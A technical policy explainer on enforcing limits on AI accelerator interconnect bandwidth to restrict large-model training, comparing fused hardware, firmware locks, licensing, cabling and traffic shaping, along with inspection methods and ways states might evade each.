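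In October 2023, a year after introducing the bandwidth test, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that interconnect bandwidth would no longer decide which chips needed a license. Arithmetic performance alone could make a license necessary, and a new threshold for performance per unit of chip area would cover smaller chips that buyers might combine. The Bureau made the change because chips below the old thresholds "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications," as quoted by Export Compliance Daily. The new rule effectively banned the A800 and H800 from China, according to CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800*.

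According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, the Bureau still used the same update to request proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls.

### What a much deeper cut would need

Removing some of an accelerator's links would leave far more bandwidth than the caps in these proposals allow. Removing 17 of the 18 NVLink ports on a GB200 accelerator would still leave 50 GB/s in each direction. Even a single PCIe lane at the standard's slowest speed carries about 250 MB/s, 2,000 times Scher and Thiergart's cap for an entire pod. To reduce bandwidth further, a manufacturer would have to remove every outside connection and give the pod one slow port, or add a metering circuit that counts outgoing data and holds back the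 excess. The manufacturer could set the meter's rate with fuses.

A link circuit also cannot detect where its cable goes. Eight NVLink links can join a chip to others in its pod or, with different switches, to chips in the next pod. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between components, so that an accelerator could exchange data at full speed only with chips whose keys it recognizes. A manufacturer could fuse those keys at the factory and make the pod's membership permanent, as in the fixed set that Kulp and colleagues described. This would make maintenance harder, because accelerators fail often in large clusters and a pod with fixed membership could accept a replacement only if the manufacturer had enrolled it as a spare from the start.

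No manufacturer appears to sell a data-center accelerator with either feature. Several sell chips labeled for inference, but that label mostly describes price and speed.

Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025 for the prefill stage of serving, comes closest to omitting hardware useful for training. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reported that it has no NVLink and communicates over PCIe. Its PCIe connection can still carry about 128 GB/s each way, more than twice the speed of a 400 Gb/s network link. The lack of NVLink makes a chip worse at training but does not make training impossible. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B on accelerators that used a slower version of PCIe.

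Chips based on designs from Groq, a company whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025, depend on links even more than ordinary accelerators do. Each chip keeps its part of the model in a few hundred megabytes of memory on the die, so a large model has to be spread over hundreds of chips. Having so little memory also makes them poor training chips. The rack Nvidia announced in March 2026 joins 256 of them. Google presented its Ironwood TPU in 2025 as a chip for the "age of inference," but it connects up to 9,216 of them in one cluster and also offers them for training. Nvidia's H20, an inference-oriented chip for the Chinese market, kept its full NVLink speed, and IFP, another Washington think tank, says Tencent may have used it to train a large model.

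An agreement would therefore have to list every connection on the chip and the speed of each, because it could not rely on a manufacturer's product category.

### How inspectors could check the silicon

The right check depends on whether the manufacturer left the link circuits out of the design or disabled them with fuses. A factory prints all the dies of one design from the same set of masks, the stencils that define the circuit. If the masks contain no link circuits, none of the dies have them, so an inspector can take apart a few chips to learn whether the rest from those masks lack them too. If the manufacturer used fuses, the inspector needs a reading from every chip, because fuses can differ from chip to chip.

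The best time to verify that a chip's links are disabled is at final test, when the factory puts each packaged chip into a machine that touches all of its contacts. An inspector in the room could watch the machine read the fuses and then try to start every link that should be disabled. Trying the links is more valuable than reading the fuses, since a chip with hidden circuits could report whatever fuse value its designer wanted. The inspector would record each chip's serial number and results, then look for the same serial numbers later in the data center.

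There are few enough factories to make this practical. O'Gara and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the fabrication of advanced AI chips, and that these chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023. But inspectors would have to count dies themselves rather than rely on order books. IFP reports that Huawei used shell companies to acquire more than two million advanced dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Dies that leave the factory before packaging could also end up with different wiring and fuses.

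A serial number that a chip merely reports is easy to copy, whereas a secret key that never leaves the chip is much harder to copy and would tie the identity to one physical chip. Even then, inspectors can learn little from a single visit about where the chips will be next month. CNAS describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data center to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China.

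X-rays can show the wiring inside a package without damaging it, so they can be used to check that a link has no path out. They cannot normally show the transistors and fuses on the die. In 2024, researchers in Switzerland reached a resolution of 4 nanometers, enough to see the smallest features of a modern processor. But their specimen, cut from a chip, was only a few thousandths of a millimeter across, while an H100 die covers about 800 square millimeters.

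To check the circuit itself, inspectors would have to strip randomly sampled chips layer by layer and photograph them with an electron microscope. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner and colleagues compared such images of four chips with design files in which they had made 40 small changes, and found 37 of the changes. The three they missed were all on the most advanced chip, which used a 28-nanometer process. Current accelerators have tens of billions of transistors and use processes several generations newer, and nobody has published a comparable result for them. The method also requires the design files, which Nvidia and its competitors guard closely.

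A complete spare link would be hard to hide from such an examination because high-speed link circuits are large, have a distinctive layout and sit near the edge of the die. An override for a fuse is much easier to hide because it needs only a few transistors among billions. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that a designer can even alter how a transistor behaves by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without changing the shapes visible under an ordinary microscope. Other researchers later found a way to reveal such changes with an electron microscope, but it takes more work on every sample.

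Random sampling is a good defense against large-scale cheating. If one accelerator in a hundred contains a working hidden link, an inspector who takes apart 299 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 per accelerator, that would destroy about $9 million of hardware, which is little for an agreement between major powers. Sampling is much worse at finding a few bridge devices of the kind O'Gara and colleagues warn about. To have the same chance of finding at least one of 20 altered chips in a stock of 100,000, the inspector would have to destroy about 14,000, worth over $400 million.

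### What it would cost to undo

An operator who accepts the chips as delivered can still attack them afterwards. Fault attacks, which disturb a chip at a critical moment to cause a mistake the attacker can exploit, can be cheap. In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin used one to extract secrets from the security processor in AMD chips, with about $200 of equipment and two to three hours of access to the computer. Skilled people need far longer to find such an attack than to carry it out, but a state would have to find it only once.

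Those researchers attacked a processor that runs firmware and holds keys. A metering circuit or a set of fused pod keys would present a similar target. There is much less for a startup disturbance to disrupt when a fuse feeds the link's switch directly, and no disturbance can enable a link that is physically absent. An attack that makes no permanent change must also succeed again each time the chip restarts, which is a nuisance for a few bridge devices but a serious obstacle across thousands of accelerators.

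Physical edits to a chip would be permanent. Chipmakers already correct prototypes by cutting and joining individual wires on the die with an ion beam. The machines cost millions of dollars and work on one chip at a time, so a state might use them on a few dozen accelerators but hardly on ten thousand. CNAS warns that commercial hardware protections are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the device. In an agreement between rivals, a state holding the chips could be such an attacker, so the direct fuse and the omitted circuit are worth the extra trouble.

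### The price of permanence

Built-in limits don't affect accelerators that already exist. DeepSeek exceeded the draft agreement's training ceiling with only about two thousand chips, and the world's data centers hold millions at least as good. Until these chips wear out or are controlled in some other way, operators can use them for training.

The A800 shows that a manufacturer can disable links on an existing chip within months if the design already allows it. A metering circuit or fused pod keys would need a new design, which generally takes several years to go from specification to volume production. O'Gara and colleagues cite this lead time as a reason to start the research before anyone has decided to use it. Otherwise, an agreement that came into force in a crisis would have to begin with limits on the network equipment.

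The harder problem is that the right cap keeps changing with hardware and training methods. A cap chosen at design time would reach data centers years later and last for the life of the chip. The manufacturer could include spare fuses that lower the cap further when blown, but nothing could raise it again if new services needed more bandwidth. Whoever controlled the command to blow the fuses could also cripple the operator's chips. CNAS favors bandwidth limits that the exporter can update, so that a whole generation of hardware is not tied to one approach to AI development. The Bureau could rewrite its threshold after a year, but the H800s that Nvidia had already sold kept their original links, and DeepSeek trained V3 on them.

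## Limits held by firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. The manufacturer can replace it after sale, so it can update a firmware lock as training methods change and add one to existing accelerators. If firmware had enforced the limit on the H800s, the Bureau could have tightened it on chips already in Chinese data centers, provided their owners installed an update. But anyone who manages to install different firmware can restore the hardware's full speed.

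### How the lock works

A firmware lock starts with secure boot. The manufacturer creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one secret and builds the public one, or a short fingerprint of it, into the hardware. It signs every firmware release with the private key. When the device powers up, a small program in permanent memory checks the signature against the public key and runs the firmware only if they match. Changing a single bit of the firmware makes the check fail, and nobody can produce a valid signature for the changed version without the private key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) cites Nvidia documentation showing that the H100 already uses secure boot.

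The permanent startup program has to be free of serious mistakes, because nobody can update it. In April 2018, a little over a year after the Nintendo Switch games console launched, the security researcher Kate Temkin disclosed a flaw in the startup program of its processor, Nvidia's Tegra X1. The flaw let owners run any software on roughly 15 million consoles, and Nintendo could fix it only in new units.

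A signature check also needs rollback protection. Firmware from before the limit still has a valid signature, so an operator could reinstall it. To prevent this, the chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and rejects anything older. Petrie points out that the owner has to install the update that raises this number, and that a flawed release stays usable indefinitely on any chip whose minimum has not moved past it. An operator planning to cheat would therefore want to keep some machines on an old minimum. The inspector needs evidence of both the minimum version and the running version from every accelerator. The accelerator provides this through attestation, a signed statement of its firmware and settings.

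Approved firmware can control the links once it is running. When a link starts up, the controllers at its two ends exchange test signals and settle on a speed. Firmware can cap that speed, or keep the link off until the device at the other end has proved its identity. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that each Nvidia accelerator contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, one of which has access to everything on the chip. These processors could enforce the limits, and they are harder to tamper with than a separate component because they share a die with the circuits they control. The designs are proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how finely the processors could limit a link.

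### Binding accelerators to a pod

A speed ceiling alone would slow the links inside a pod as much as those leading out of it. Kulp and colleagues therefore proposed a "fixed set," in which each accelerator would communicate at full speed with a pre-approved group of others and only slowly with everything else.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) traces a related proposal to the Bureau's request for ideas. The proposal would allow less than 1 GB/s outside the pod. Even if that limit covers the whole pod, it is 8,000 times Scher and Thiergart's cap and eight times Lucid Computing's. Ansari rates chip-level networking restrictions as speculative, the lowest of four grades of readiness. That rating is fair for the complete system, which nobody has built, but several of its parts are already on sale.

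O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. The first is a predefined pod, in which each chip may connect only to the others. The chips test for changed firmware or added devices and stop working if they find any. The second is an adjustable cap, in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its partners and limits how many it communicates with. A trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change the cap, and the chips close links if the authority lowers it.

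The second version doesn't limit the size of a cluster if each chip counts only its own partners. A common way to average gradients arranges the participants in a ring, where each one exchanges data with two neighbors. A cluster of any size could therefore train while every chip stayed within a cap of two partners. To limit the cluster's size, all the chips in a pod need the same membership list, which makes the adjustable version much more like the fixed one.

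Chips can enforce a membership list by verifying each other's identities. Each chip holds a private key that never leaves it and a manufacturer's certificate for the matching public key. When two chips connect, each sends the other a random number to sign. If both signatures are valid and both chips are on the list, they agree on a temporary key and use it to encrypt everything they exchange. Without encryption, an operator could let a listed chip pass the identity check and then connect the cable to something else. For chips without encryption hardware, O'Gara and colleagues consider occasional random identity checks as an alternative, but expect these checks to be less secure.

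The H100 has dedicated circuits for encrypting PCIe traffic but not NVLink traffic. Nvidia says its next generation, Blackwell, which includes the GB200, also encrypts NVLink. The company added this to protect customers' models and data, so the hardware for authenticated pods may spread for commercial reasons. Using that hardware to enforce a limit would still require firmware that prevents the operator from controlling the membership list.

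O'Gara and colleagues note that data can also bypass NVLink by travelling over PCIe to the server's CPU and from there to accelerators elsewhere. They suggest adding delay to PCIe connections as a deterrent. This would slow training methods that exchange data at every layer, but it would hardly affect a method that sends one large update every 20 minutes. Firmware could instead count the bytes leaving over PCIe, but the accelerator cannot detect whether the CPU keeps them in the server or forwards them to another pod. The pod therefore needs a second limit at its network cards or switches.

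O'Gara and colleagues do not settle which component should enforce the limits. Network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. Management software has information about the whole cluster, but the operator controls it and it differs between vendors.

Replacing broken chips is also an open problem, though an easier one with a firmware lock than with fused keys. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it traced about 220 interruptions in 54 days to faulty accelerators or their memory. At that rate, a pod of 72 would have six or seven such faults a year, although many would not require a new chip. The authority can sign a new list that includes the replacement, but it must also remove the old chip. Otherwise, an operator could enlarge its pod by reporting failures that never happened.

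An operator could also extract a chip's private key and put it in a device of its own, which would then pass the identity check, or forge an instruction that raises the cap. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether the cap can be changed remotely without giving moderately resourced attackers an easy way around it.

### Licenses that expire

Offline licensing, which Kulp and colleagues also proposed, limits how long a chip can run before its owner must renew its license. Petrie worked out a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each license is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number to prevent reuse, and allows a set number of clock cycles. His example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, about six days of use at an H100's speed. The firmware counts down the cycles and stops the chip at zero unless it has another valid license. The file can be delivered on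 a memory stick, so the scheme works in data centers with no internet connection.

Petrie's license controls the whole chip, but a license could control the chip's links instead. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could meter data sent over NVLink or PCIe, among other quantities. An allowance of 10.8 GB a day per pod equals the data sent at a continuous 1 Mb/s, and it would slow low-communication training about as much as a 1 Mb/s limit would. In Scher and Thiergart's calculation, each compressed update for Llama 3.1 405B is 8.1 GB, so the pod could complete only one or two exchanges a day, however quickly it sent the data.

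The design also has to specify what happens when a license expires. According to Ansari, the chip in Kulp and colleagues' version falls back to 1 percent of its computing performance, which would end serving as well as training. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticizes full shutdowns for disrupting other work on the same system and argues for controls that slow a chip by degrees. Under an inference-only agreement, an expired license could reduce the links out of the pod to their lowest setting without slowing computation. An operator who left the agreement would keep its services but lose any extra bandwidth the other parties had approved.

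Withholding new licenses takes effect slowly if the operator has stockpiled old ones. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attested proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. The chip also needs a tamper-resistant record of which licenses it has used. Spare one-time fuses could store this record, but Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. With 100 bits and a service life of five years, each license would have to last at least 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could request fresh approval every time it starts.

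Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and deploy the system within a year, compared with two to four years for a version built into the hardware. He made these estimates without access to the chips' internal designs. The commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which sells licenses that switch on features already present in some of Intel's server processors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also predicts that firmware licensing will be quick but warns that well-resourced operators may be able to tamper with it.

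### A separate guarding processor

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would move enforcement to a second processor that shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with the accelerator. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. It also requires that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

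The guarding processor would monitor the instructions and data going to and from the accelerator. It could therefore apply a bandwidth limit to PCIe as well as NVLink, and encrypt the traffic it lets through. If it detected someone opening the enclosure, it would erase its keys or blow fuses that disable the chip.

The processor could also hold the public keys of several governments in its permanent memory and accept a higher bandwidth limit only if all of those governments, or an agreed majority, had signed it. Ansari reports that the designers recommend building on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for security processors, so that each side's engineers could examine the circuits and software.

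Ansari objects that putting all enforcement in one processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much passing all of an accelerator's traffic through it would slow the accelerator. The slowdown could be large at NVLink speeds. Petrie has also proposed spreading enforcement over thousands of tiny security blocks across the die. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, but the blocks would have no enclosure around them.

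FlexHEG's designers expect strong physical security to take several years, and say early versions may have to use weaker protection and simpler rules. An earlier CNAS report (2024) recommends making chips tamper-evident before trying to make them tamper-proof. Any attempt to open or alter a tamper-evident chip leaves permanent traces. Tamper-evident hardware could be enough where inspectors visit regularly and can find the traces before a prohibited training run is finished.

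### What happened to commercial locks

Companies have long sold hardware that can do more than its firmware or drivers allow. Their customers had smaller budgets than a state, but they had physical possession of the device and little to fear from being caught bypassing these limits.

In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a gaming card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia published a test driver containing internal code that lifted the limit on some systems. It withdrew the driver, but copies kept circulating and worked on cards it had already sold. In May it began selling revised cards that this driver did not unlock. By August the developers of a mining program had recovered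 about 70 percent of the revised cards' full speed, and in May 2022 NiceHash, a marketplace for mining, recovered the full speed. Nvidia had little reason to restore the limit after Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

The limiter had to recognize one kind of calculation while letting others run, which is harder than locking a link. Petrie notes that his own licensing scheme, unlike the limiter, does not need to distinguish between workloads. Nvidia's accidental release is the more relevant failure, because a manufacturer could make the same mistake with any lock that it can lift with a signed release.

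Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card is a closer comparison, because Nvidia locked a link between cards. Its driver did not let two 4090s exchange data directly over PCIe, a feature that Nvidia's professional cards offer. The card went on sale in October 2022. In April 2024 the startup tiny corp published a modified version of Nvidia's open-source driver that enabled direct transfers, so the lock held for about 18 months. Nvidia cannot stop owners from running a different driver, because the driver runs on the owner's computer and the card's secure boot does not cover it.

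Makers of network switches have also sold port speed by license. The fast ports on some of Brocade's ICX switches ran at 1 Gb/s until the customer bought a license for 10 Gb/s. Several years after Brocade launched these switches, hobbyists on the ServeTheHome forum shared ways to unlock second-hand units. Their guides are the main evidence, so it is hard to say exactly how long the lock held. The maker could change the scheme in new firmware, but owners of old switches did not need to install it. On later ICX models, customers could unlock the ports by declaring that they had bought a license. That works for companies that fear an audit or a lawsuit, but it would do little to stop a state.

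These cases involved the driver and the license file, which secure boot does not protect, so they do not show that firmware locks always fail. Where Nvidia has relied on signed firmware alone, the lock has lasted longer. Since 2014, its graphics cards have required Nvidia-signed firmware for certain functions, including power management. The volunteers who write Nouveau, an independent open-source driver, have never been able to run cards from the first few years of that policy at full speed. However, there was little demand for a way around the lock because Nvidia's own driver already offered full speed, so this is only moderate evidence that such a lock would withstand a determined government.

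### Who holds the signing key

A government that obtains the manufacturer's private key might not need to break the lock, because it can sign new firmware that leaves out the limit, and every chip of that type will accept it. Rollback protection does not prevent this, because the new release can have a higher version number. An operator with the software ready could install it across a cluster in hours, whereas it would have to repeat a physical attack on each chip.

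Such keys have been stolen. In 2023 criminals published data from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, that included private keys for signing startup software. The security company Binarly found that some of them protected the startup process on 116 MSI products. The processors in those computers hold the matching public key in fuses that can be set only once, so MSI could not replace it. A year earlier, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, demanded that it remove the mining limiter, and leaked two certificates that others used to sign malicious Windows programs. There is no public evidence that the group obtained the keys that protect accelerator firmware.

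A state may not need to steal the key either. The US government could order Nvidia to sign special firmware for American clusters, and China could do the same with Huawei. An inspector from the rival state could not rule this out by checking the signature, because it would be valid.

Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each license. This protects against the theft of one regulator's key. But in his design the regulators' public keys are part of the firmware, which the manufacturer alone signs, so the manufacturer could replace those keys with its own or remove the license check. Joint consent would require a permanent startup program that runs only firmware signed by both sides, and existing accelerators have no such program. Petrie estimates that a firmware update could impose a limit on them within about a year. However, the manufacturer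 and its government could lift that limit without anyone else's consent.

Buyers also worry that the same power could be used against them. In May 2025 US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on exported AI chips. On July 31, shortly after the US government had agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking, and claims by unnamed US experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that the chips should never have kill switches either, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them.

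The regulator published no technical evidence for its allegation, and it had other reasons to discourage purchases, since China wants its companies to buy domestic accelerators. Even so, the possibility of remote control was enough to cause a trade dispute. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, because many states would not accept another party having that power over their hardware.

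An agreement could reduce this fear by restricting what the keys can do. If withholding a signature could only lower the bandwidth between pods, and never stop a chip or slow its arithmetic, a hostile government could not use it to shut down another country's AI services. The government could still block increases those services came to need, so the parties would have to agree on a minimum bandwidth that no one could take away.

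## Limits made by cabling, switches and traffic shaping

An operator can also slow the network around the accelerators without changing the accelerators or their firmware. This needs no cooperation from the chip's manufacturer, and it works on hardware already in data centers. But the accelerators remain fully capable of training, so the limit lasts only as long as the cables, ports and switches stay as the inspector left them.

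### Cables and ports

The most physical limit is to unplug the scale-out cables between pods. If the pod is a GB200 rack, its 72 accelerators keep their NVLink connections and can still serve any model that fits in the rack, while users' requests arrive over a separate network. An inspector can see whether the sockets are empty. Moving the cables off site makes them harder to reconnect, as does removing the transceivers, which convert between electrical signals and the light carried by fiber cables.

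Another option is to replace the fast fiber between pods with ordinary copper network cable. Scher and Thiergart expect that a useful cap would have to be stricter, because standard Ethernet cables carry at least 1 Gb/s, a thousand times their illustrative figure. A cable's rated speed is also only a guaranteed minimum. A cable sold for 1 Gb/s over 100 meters can often carry 10 Gb/s over the few meters between neighboring racks, so the ports at its ends limit the speed more than the copper does.

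Those ports agree on a speed when the link starts up, and an administrator can hold them below their maximum. Nvidia's *Linking DGXs, Switches, ConnectX-7 & ConnectX-8 Adapters, and BlueField-3 DPUs Overview* says that many, but not all, transceivers can drop to slower speeds. These settings alone don't go low enough, because the fast ports in data centers usually stop at about 10 Gb/s. If each accelerator in the rack kept one link at that speed, the rack could still exchange 720 Gb/s with the outside.

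A slow port is a much more effective limit when it is the rack's only outside connection. A single 1 Gb/s Ethernet port meets Lucid Computing's cap without special equipment, and no setting can make that port faster. This method can't enforce a cap of 1 Mb/s, because the slowest Ethernet speed in common use is 10 Mb/s.

### Segments and traffic shaping

Operators who want to keep the fast cables can separate pods in software by dividing their switch ports into segments that exchange no data. Cloud companies do this to keep customers apart, and Nokia's reference design *AI Cluster with Backend Frontend and Storage Networks* covers isolating both servers and GPUs under its features for sharing a cluster. The separation is seldom complete, because all pods have to reach the gateway that handles users' requests, and usually the same storage servers. Any machine with access to two segments can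 copy data between them at full speed, so the shared connections also need a data rate cap.

A traffic shaper imposes such a cap by delaying data packets. The usual method is a token bucket, in which each token is permission to send one byte (unrelated to a language model's tokens). The bucket gains *r* tokens per second and holds at most *B*. The shaper holds a packet of *n* bytes until the bucket contains at least *n* tokens, then removes *n* tokens and sends the packet. At most *B + rt* bytes can therefore get through in any period of *t* seconds.

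Suppose the sustained rate *r* is 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) and the burst allowance *B* is 7.5 MB, which a pod builds up in one minute of sending nothing. The pod can then send five 1.4 MB images at the full speed of the link. A sixth has to wait about 7 seconds, because only 0.5 MB of credit remains. The allowance makes the cap far less annoying for users. It would save a cheater only one minute on each of the 8.1 GB compressed updates in Scher and Thiergart's calculation, because the first 7.5 MB would leave immediately but the rest would take 18 hours.

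Switches can also favor one kind of traffic over another, and the effect can look like a cap. When Tolly, a company that evaluates network equipment, turned on a priority setting for AI traffic in a test of Dell switches, other traffic on the same link fell from 199,554 Mb/s to 6.74 Mb/s. The other traffic slowed only because AI traffic was filling the link, and it would have recovered its speed on a quiet link, so an inspector should not accept a priority setting in place of a shaper.

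### The two-position switch

A traffic shaper's rate is set in its configuration, so a camera cannot record it. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose network equipment with a two-position physical switch, which would set the rate to either about 1 Mb/s or the usual 400 Gb/s. All of a pod's outside traffic would go through this equipment, and security cameras and visiting inspectors could see the switch's position. They estimate that the equipment would take less than two years to develop and require little change to existing technology. Until then, plugging and unplugging cables would serve the same purpose.

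The camera shows only the lever, so the footage is reliable only if the lever actually controls the link's speed. A lever that physically moves a fiber from a fast socket to a slow one would be easy to trust. If the lever only signals a processor that sets the rate, altered software could leave the pod at 400 Gb/s with the lever at 1 Mb/s. For a similar reason, Scher and Thiergart want to monitor the supply chain for interconnect equipment, in case someone has made an approved slow cable faster than it should be.

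### Getting the model into the pod

The fast position exists because pods must load models. Loading Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days at 1 Mb/s but takes 16 seconds at 400 Gb/s.

An operator can avoid repeated loading by keeping a copy of the model on drives inside the pod. Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components* describes four drives in each server tray that typically serve as a fast local cache. Lucid Computing's example rack has 4 TB of fast storage, which is too little for its 6 TB model, so after a power failure the rack would need about 13 hours to reload the model at 1 Gb/s. Bigger drives would avoid this delay, but they would also give a cheater room for training data. Lucid Computing wants inspectors to check that storage stays within a declared maximum.

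New models still have to cross the boundary. Scher and Thiergart would allow a window of fast transfer, for instance once every 48 hours, during which anything can pass in either direction. Pods could use the window to average their weights, but at the pace of Meta's training run they would take about 28,000 steps every 48 hours, and their copies of the model would drift far apart. The original DiLoCo experiments averaged every 500 steps. Long windows are more dangerous because the pods could train together normally until the window closed. One minute is plenty for loading a model, and the inspector could stagger the windows so that no two pods have fast connections at the same time.

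In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own test, traffic exceeded the 1 MB/s limit whenever a model loaded. They suggest passing the weights through a server that the inspector trusts. The server would confirm that the weights belong to an approved model, perhaps by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint, and then send them on at full speed. Freshly trained weights would not get this faster transfer, which would make it harder for an operator doing reinforcement learning to keep loading new versions of a model and generating rollouts with them on the pod. However, the server would handle the operator's most valuable secret, and avoiding that is one of the main attractions of a bandwidth cap. The fingerprint would also show only that the file matches the approved one, not how the operator made it.

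Fiber links normally carry the two directions on separate strands. Loading a model needs only the incoming strand, so the pod's fast connection could leave out the outgoing one. Power plants and military networks already use such one-way links, known as data diodes. The pod could then receive a model in seconds while its own updates left at 1 Mb/s. Ordinary network software waits for confirmation that data has arrived, which a one-way link can't return, so the loading server would need to use error correction or repeated transmission instead.

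Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest limiting the total data transferred over a long period. A quota large enough to load Llama 3.1 405B once a month averages 2.5 Mb/s. If the same quota applied to outgoing data, it would allow a hundred compressed updates, and low-communication training would run about 40 times slower, well short of the hundredfold target. A quota of one load a week would slow training only about tenfold. Separate quotas for incoming and outgoing data would avoid most of this loss of effectiveness.

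One-way loading through a checked server lets the least data through. A short window of high-speed traffic is much easier to set up and would probably be enough at first, as long as no training method can work with such infrequent data exchanges.

### Other ways out of the pod

The parties could also put the limiter inside each server tray, the drawer-like unit that holds a few accelerators and their processors. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, which can filter or slow traffic independently of the server's software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that works on AI verification, prototyped tray-level limits with DPUs in 2026. They call the work a success but give no speeds and don't mention any attempts to evade the limits. Their report is evidence that such limits can be built with equipment already on sale, but not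 that they would work against an owner who tried to bypass them.

Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested how fast Nvidia's BlueField-3, a 400 Gb/s DPU, could compute fingerprints of network traffic. The hardware-accelerated method stopped improving at about 162 Gb/s. This doesn't rule out using a DPU as a limiter, because counting and delaying packets is much lighter work. But a DPU that also had to fingerprint everything in a fast window could not keep up.

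A DPU can limit only the traffic that passes through it. For each tray of its GB300 rack, the successor to the GB200, Nvidia lists four adapters for the main compute network and a separate DPU, which connects the tray to the network for storage and routine management. A cap on the DPU leaves the four compute adapters at full speed. Nvidia's *Networking Hardware* gives the DPU's capacity as about 480 Gb/s. If the operator unplugs the compute adapters instead, the rack's 18 DPUs can still send a total of about 1,080 GB/s, eight times what Scher and Thiergart calculated for ordinary training on 128 H100s. A cluster without a main compute network could therefore still train by exchanging data at every step, provided its storage switches could carry the load.

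Operators keep these networks apart for efficiency, and the separation is weak evidence of what each could carry. In *What are the bandwidth limits per instance or public IP*, CoreWeave, which rents out AI clusters, directs customers to InfiniBand for training on several servers but describes the ordinary Ethernet network as designed for nearly the full speed of the hardware. According to Nvidia's GB200 documentation, the DPU's ports can switch to InfiniBand.

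To close every route, an inspector has to deal with all of these:

- **The compute network**, with up to 800 Gb/s per accelerator in the GB300.
- **Scale-up links that leave the pod.** NVLink stops at the edge of a GB200 rack, but Google's TPUs use their fast links between racks too.
- **The storage network**, which often also carries routine management traffic.
- **The front-end network**, which brings in users' requests and returns the answers.
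- **Repair and monitoring ports**, which let technicians control a tray even when its main system is off. They usually run at 1 Gb/s, so the 18 trays of one rack have 18 Gb/s between them.
- **Empty expansion slots and USB ports**, where an operator could add an undeclared network card.
- **Radio.** Scher and Thiergart warn that about 500 Mb/s, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough to join a distributed training run. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shell that blocks radio signals.
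- **Drives that people carry.** A compressed update of 8.1 GB fits on a memory stick.

The cap has to apply to the pod's total bandwidth, because five networks capped at 1 Mb/s each give the pod 5 Mb/s. The simplest arrangement is to run storage, management and user traffic over one physical link with one limiter and leave every other socket empty. Operators would then have to fit logs and software updates into the same allowance as users' requests.

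### Sending requests to pods at random

Lucid Computing's design gives each pod one outside connection with a shaper on it, and adds a load balancer that sends every user request to a randomly chosen pod. Pods have no direct route to each other. The operator and inspector would agree on the design of the load balancer, which would not record requests. They could also install two shapers in series, one made by each side, so that neither has to trust the other's device.

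Random routing defends against pipeline parallelism. A pod that finishes its stage of the model has to get the activations to a pod holding the next stage. If only a fraction *f* of the pods hold that stage, delivery takes 1/*f* attempts on average, and each failed attempt uses up another pod's incoming allowance.

Lucid Computing's estimate of at least a 350-fold slowdown comes from applying this to a new model of 60 trillion weights. The weights and other data needed to train it take up 480 TB, and a rack with 30.5 TB of memory holds about one-sixteenth of that. The model therefore needs at least 16 stages, and *f* is about 1/16. With *S* stages, the activations and corrections for each token cross a boundary between pods 2(*S* − 1) times, so training slows by a factor of at least

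τ × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* / (*f* × β)

where τ is the number of tokens per second a pod could otherwise process, *b* is the size of one token's activations, and β is the cap. Lucid Computing uses 12,000 tokens per second, 32 KB and 125 MB/s, which gives a factor of about 1,500. Fourfold compression of the activations reduces this to about 370. Without random routing, *f* would be 1 and the slowdown only about 24-fold.

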